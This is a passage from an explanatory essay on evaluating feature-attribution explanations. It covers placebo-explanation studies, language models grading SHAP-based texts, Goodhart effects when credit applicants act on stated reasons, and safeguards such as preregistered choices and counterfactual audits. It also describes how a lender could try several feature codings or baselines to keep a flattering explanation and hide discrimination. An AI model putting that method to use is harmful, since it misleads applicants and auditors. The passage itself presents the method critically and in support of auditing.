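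The researchers also tested whether common quality scores predicted clarity or participants' confidence, and found no positive association for the standard scores. Participants were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although many designers assume that short explanations are easier to use. The researchers didn't test the scores against accuracy, and such a test would probably have found little because accuracy differed so little between versions.

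A company that used these results to choose an explanation would choose a different one for each target. Baseline Shapley with zeros did best on a deletion test, which measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the top-ranked features are removed, but it got the lowest ratings for clarity. Conditioning raised confidence the most, although it can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. The version rated clearest draws each absent feature separately from the population. There is no good evidence that any of these choices would improve decisions.

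Comparing explanations with no explanation also can't show whether an explanation's content matters. To test that, researchers use placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) describes a large experiment with such a control. Feature attributions improved people's decisions only marginally, and in some cases made them worse.

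Placebo explanations can also increase trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with them. In one, a placebo made a recommendation system seem as trustworthy as a real explanation did. In another, placebos made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation will score better than no explanation on most measures, so a satisfaction survey that compares a new method with no explanation is weak evidence for the method.

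Companies can also ask language models to rate explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had produced from SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. In an earlier study, such texts had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The researchers then asked the same two models to judge how far off each forecast was. The models chose the right error range in 41.7% of cases when given the data, the SHAP values and the forecaster's past accuracy, and in 39.2% when also given the written explanation.

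Placebo texts raised the models' confidence as well. When the forecasting model received unusual inputs, the explanations made the judges less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable. This is only indirect evidence about human readers, but it is good reason to be cautious about using language models to grade explanations.

Some explanations are useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* follows an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people learned to solve chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant. Those who got explanations they could act on did significantly better on later tests than those who got placebo explanations. Testing performance revealed a difference between the two kinds of explanation that a satisfaction survey could not.

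### When people act on the stated reasons

A refused applicant has a reason to change whatever the notice lists. If the feature's effect is non-monotonic, she can go too far. A notice that gives high credit utilisation as a reason may lead her to cut it to 0%, slightly past the best range for a FICO score. That overshoot lowers her score only a little, but on a U-shaped curve, overshooting can undo all the progress. In the clinic's BMI model, a patient who goes from 33 to 25 lowers their score by 0.64, and one who continues to 17 loses the whole gain. This is an extremal Goodhart effect if the patient follows the rule that lower is better, which holds at 33 and fails below 25.

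When features have a joint effect, an applicant may change one of them without reducing her penalty, as in the earlier case where either a short credit history or high utilisation was enough to trigger the whole penalty. The attribution was incomplete from the start, and her effort didn't make it less accurate, so this failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law is relevant when applicants' responses change what a feature reveals about them. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, analyse a lender that estimates a model using data from past borrowers, who had no reason to manipulate it. Future borrowers see the model and can raise a reported feature at some cost, without changing their chance of repaying.

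Suppose borrowers with true values of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and the lender's model correctly links these values to repayment:

| True value | Chance of repaying | Reported value if everyone adds 1 | Reported value if only the first borrower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 3 | 2 |

If everyone adds 1, the lender overestimates each chance of repaying by 10 percentage points. It can correct this by lowering all its predictions by 10 points, but then the borrowers have paid for the manipulation and gained nothing. If only the first borrower adds 1, the lender can no longer tell the first two apart. People who report 1 now repay 65% of the time instead of 70%, and no adjustment can recover the lost information.

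The second case is closer to what Gamba and Hennesy expect under their standard models, because borrowers with low scores have the most to gain. A given improvement in the predicted chance of repaying lowers the interest rate more when that chance is small. Gamba and Hennesy also prove that the model's coefficients must change after manipulation unless the feature never predicted repayment, in which case nobody gains by manipulating it.

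A lender that anticipates manipulation can often reduce it by giving the feature less weight. However, if manipulation comes in a fixed amount and the feature is a strong predictor, the best policy can be to give it more weight, so that everybody manipulates and the lender can apply a simple correction. These results are mathematical, and a lender would need to know what manipulation costs its borrowers before relying on them. As evidence that companies do manipulate, Gamba and Hennesy cite two studies of firms that managed their reported earnings before issuing bonds.

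An applicant's response to a stated reason can be a real improvement rather than gaming, depending on how it affects her ability to repay. If she pays off debt from her savings, she lowers her utilisation and probably her risk of default. If she instead gets a higher credit limit that lowers her utilisation by the same percentage, she still owes just as much. Under a model that scores only utilisation, her score improves equally in both cases, and any attribution for that model shows the same improvement.

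A lender can study whether changing a feature lowers defaults by comparing later defaults among applicants who changed it in different ways. The comparison needs care because people who pay off debt may also be more cautious in other ways. If the change lowers defaults, the lender benefits from encouraging it, and the reason on the notice is good advice. If it doesn't, a more precise notice would mainly help applicants game the model.

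### Choosing the explanation that looks best

The person who produces an explanation can also optimise it. A developer has to choose a baseline, which features to group and how to code the data, and each choice can change how the features rank. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit records, switching the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. A lender could try several versions, all correctly calculated, and keep the one it liked best.

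Suppose a lender tries ten versions, each with a 20% chance of leaving out an unwelcome reason. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one leaves it out would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower.

In experiments with US census data, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary choices about how to code features can substantially change how important a feature appears, even when the model stays fixed (*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*). The affected features included protected characteristics such as age and race. Someone could use this to hide discrimination, and the coding is easy to overlook because it seems like a technical detail. Discrimination can also be hidden by accident, since analysts often have good reasons for these choices. The experiments didn't measure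 how often companies do it on purpose.

The scores satisfy completeness under every coding, so an auditor who checks only their total would accept any coding. A low attribution for age is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores age.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The simplest way to avoid picking a flattering explanation is to make the methodological choices before seeing any results. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It covers the model and the output being explained, how features are defined and grouped, the baseline, how absent features are handled, and the sampling method. It also includes the properties the method satisfies, the calculation error, the results of basic checks, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

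They propose the checklist and illustrate it with two short examples, but they don't test whether it changes what researchers report or how well readers understand it. The checklist would have the clear benefit of making a hidden baseline or grouping visible. But a lender could still try ten versions and then fill in the checklist for its favourite. To prevent that, the lender would have to record its choices in advance and apply them to every applicant. The case for doing so rests on measurements of the problem's size, such as the 32% above, rather than on a trial of the remedy.

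*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a similar form for the quality measures themselves. One field, "gaming risk", is for describing how a method could get a high score without improving the property the measure is meant to capture. For comprehensiveness, the entry could describe the trick Hsia and colleagues used. Reporting several measures should also make gaming harder. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this might have slowed the decline on their leaderboard, but they didn't test the idea.

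Sarpong and Commey recommend checking whether the attributions change when the model's learned parameters are replaced with random ones. If they barely change, they can't reveal much about what the model has learned. Some popular methods for images have failed this check. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, and it doesn't prevent someone from choosing a flattering baseline.

Outside checks of the model's behaviour have stronger support. Running the model again on a changed input directly shows the effect of that change, regardless of the attribution. In Kamalov's dementia study, checking written claims against new runs of the model raised their accuracy to 99.9%. For a lender's model, an auditor could change only an applicant's age and compare the two scores, and changing how the explanation codes age can't affect that result.

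The inputs should be realistic, as *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* argues for tests of explanations. Hsia and colleagues' program could inflate the scores because text fragments are easy to tell from complete texts, but an application with one plausible entry changed is much harder to tell from a genuine one. The auditor also has to test the same model that makes the decisions. The auditor should choose the cases after the lender has finalized the model, or the lender could adjust it to pass only on those cases.
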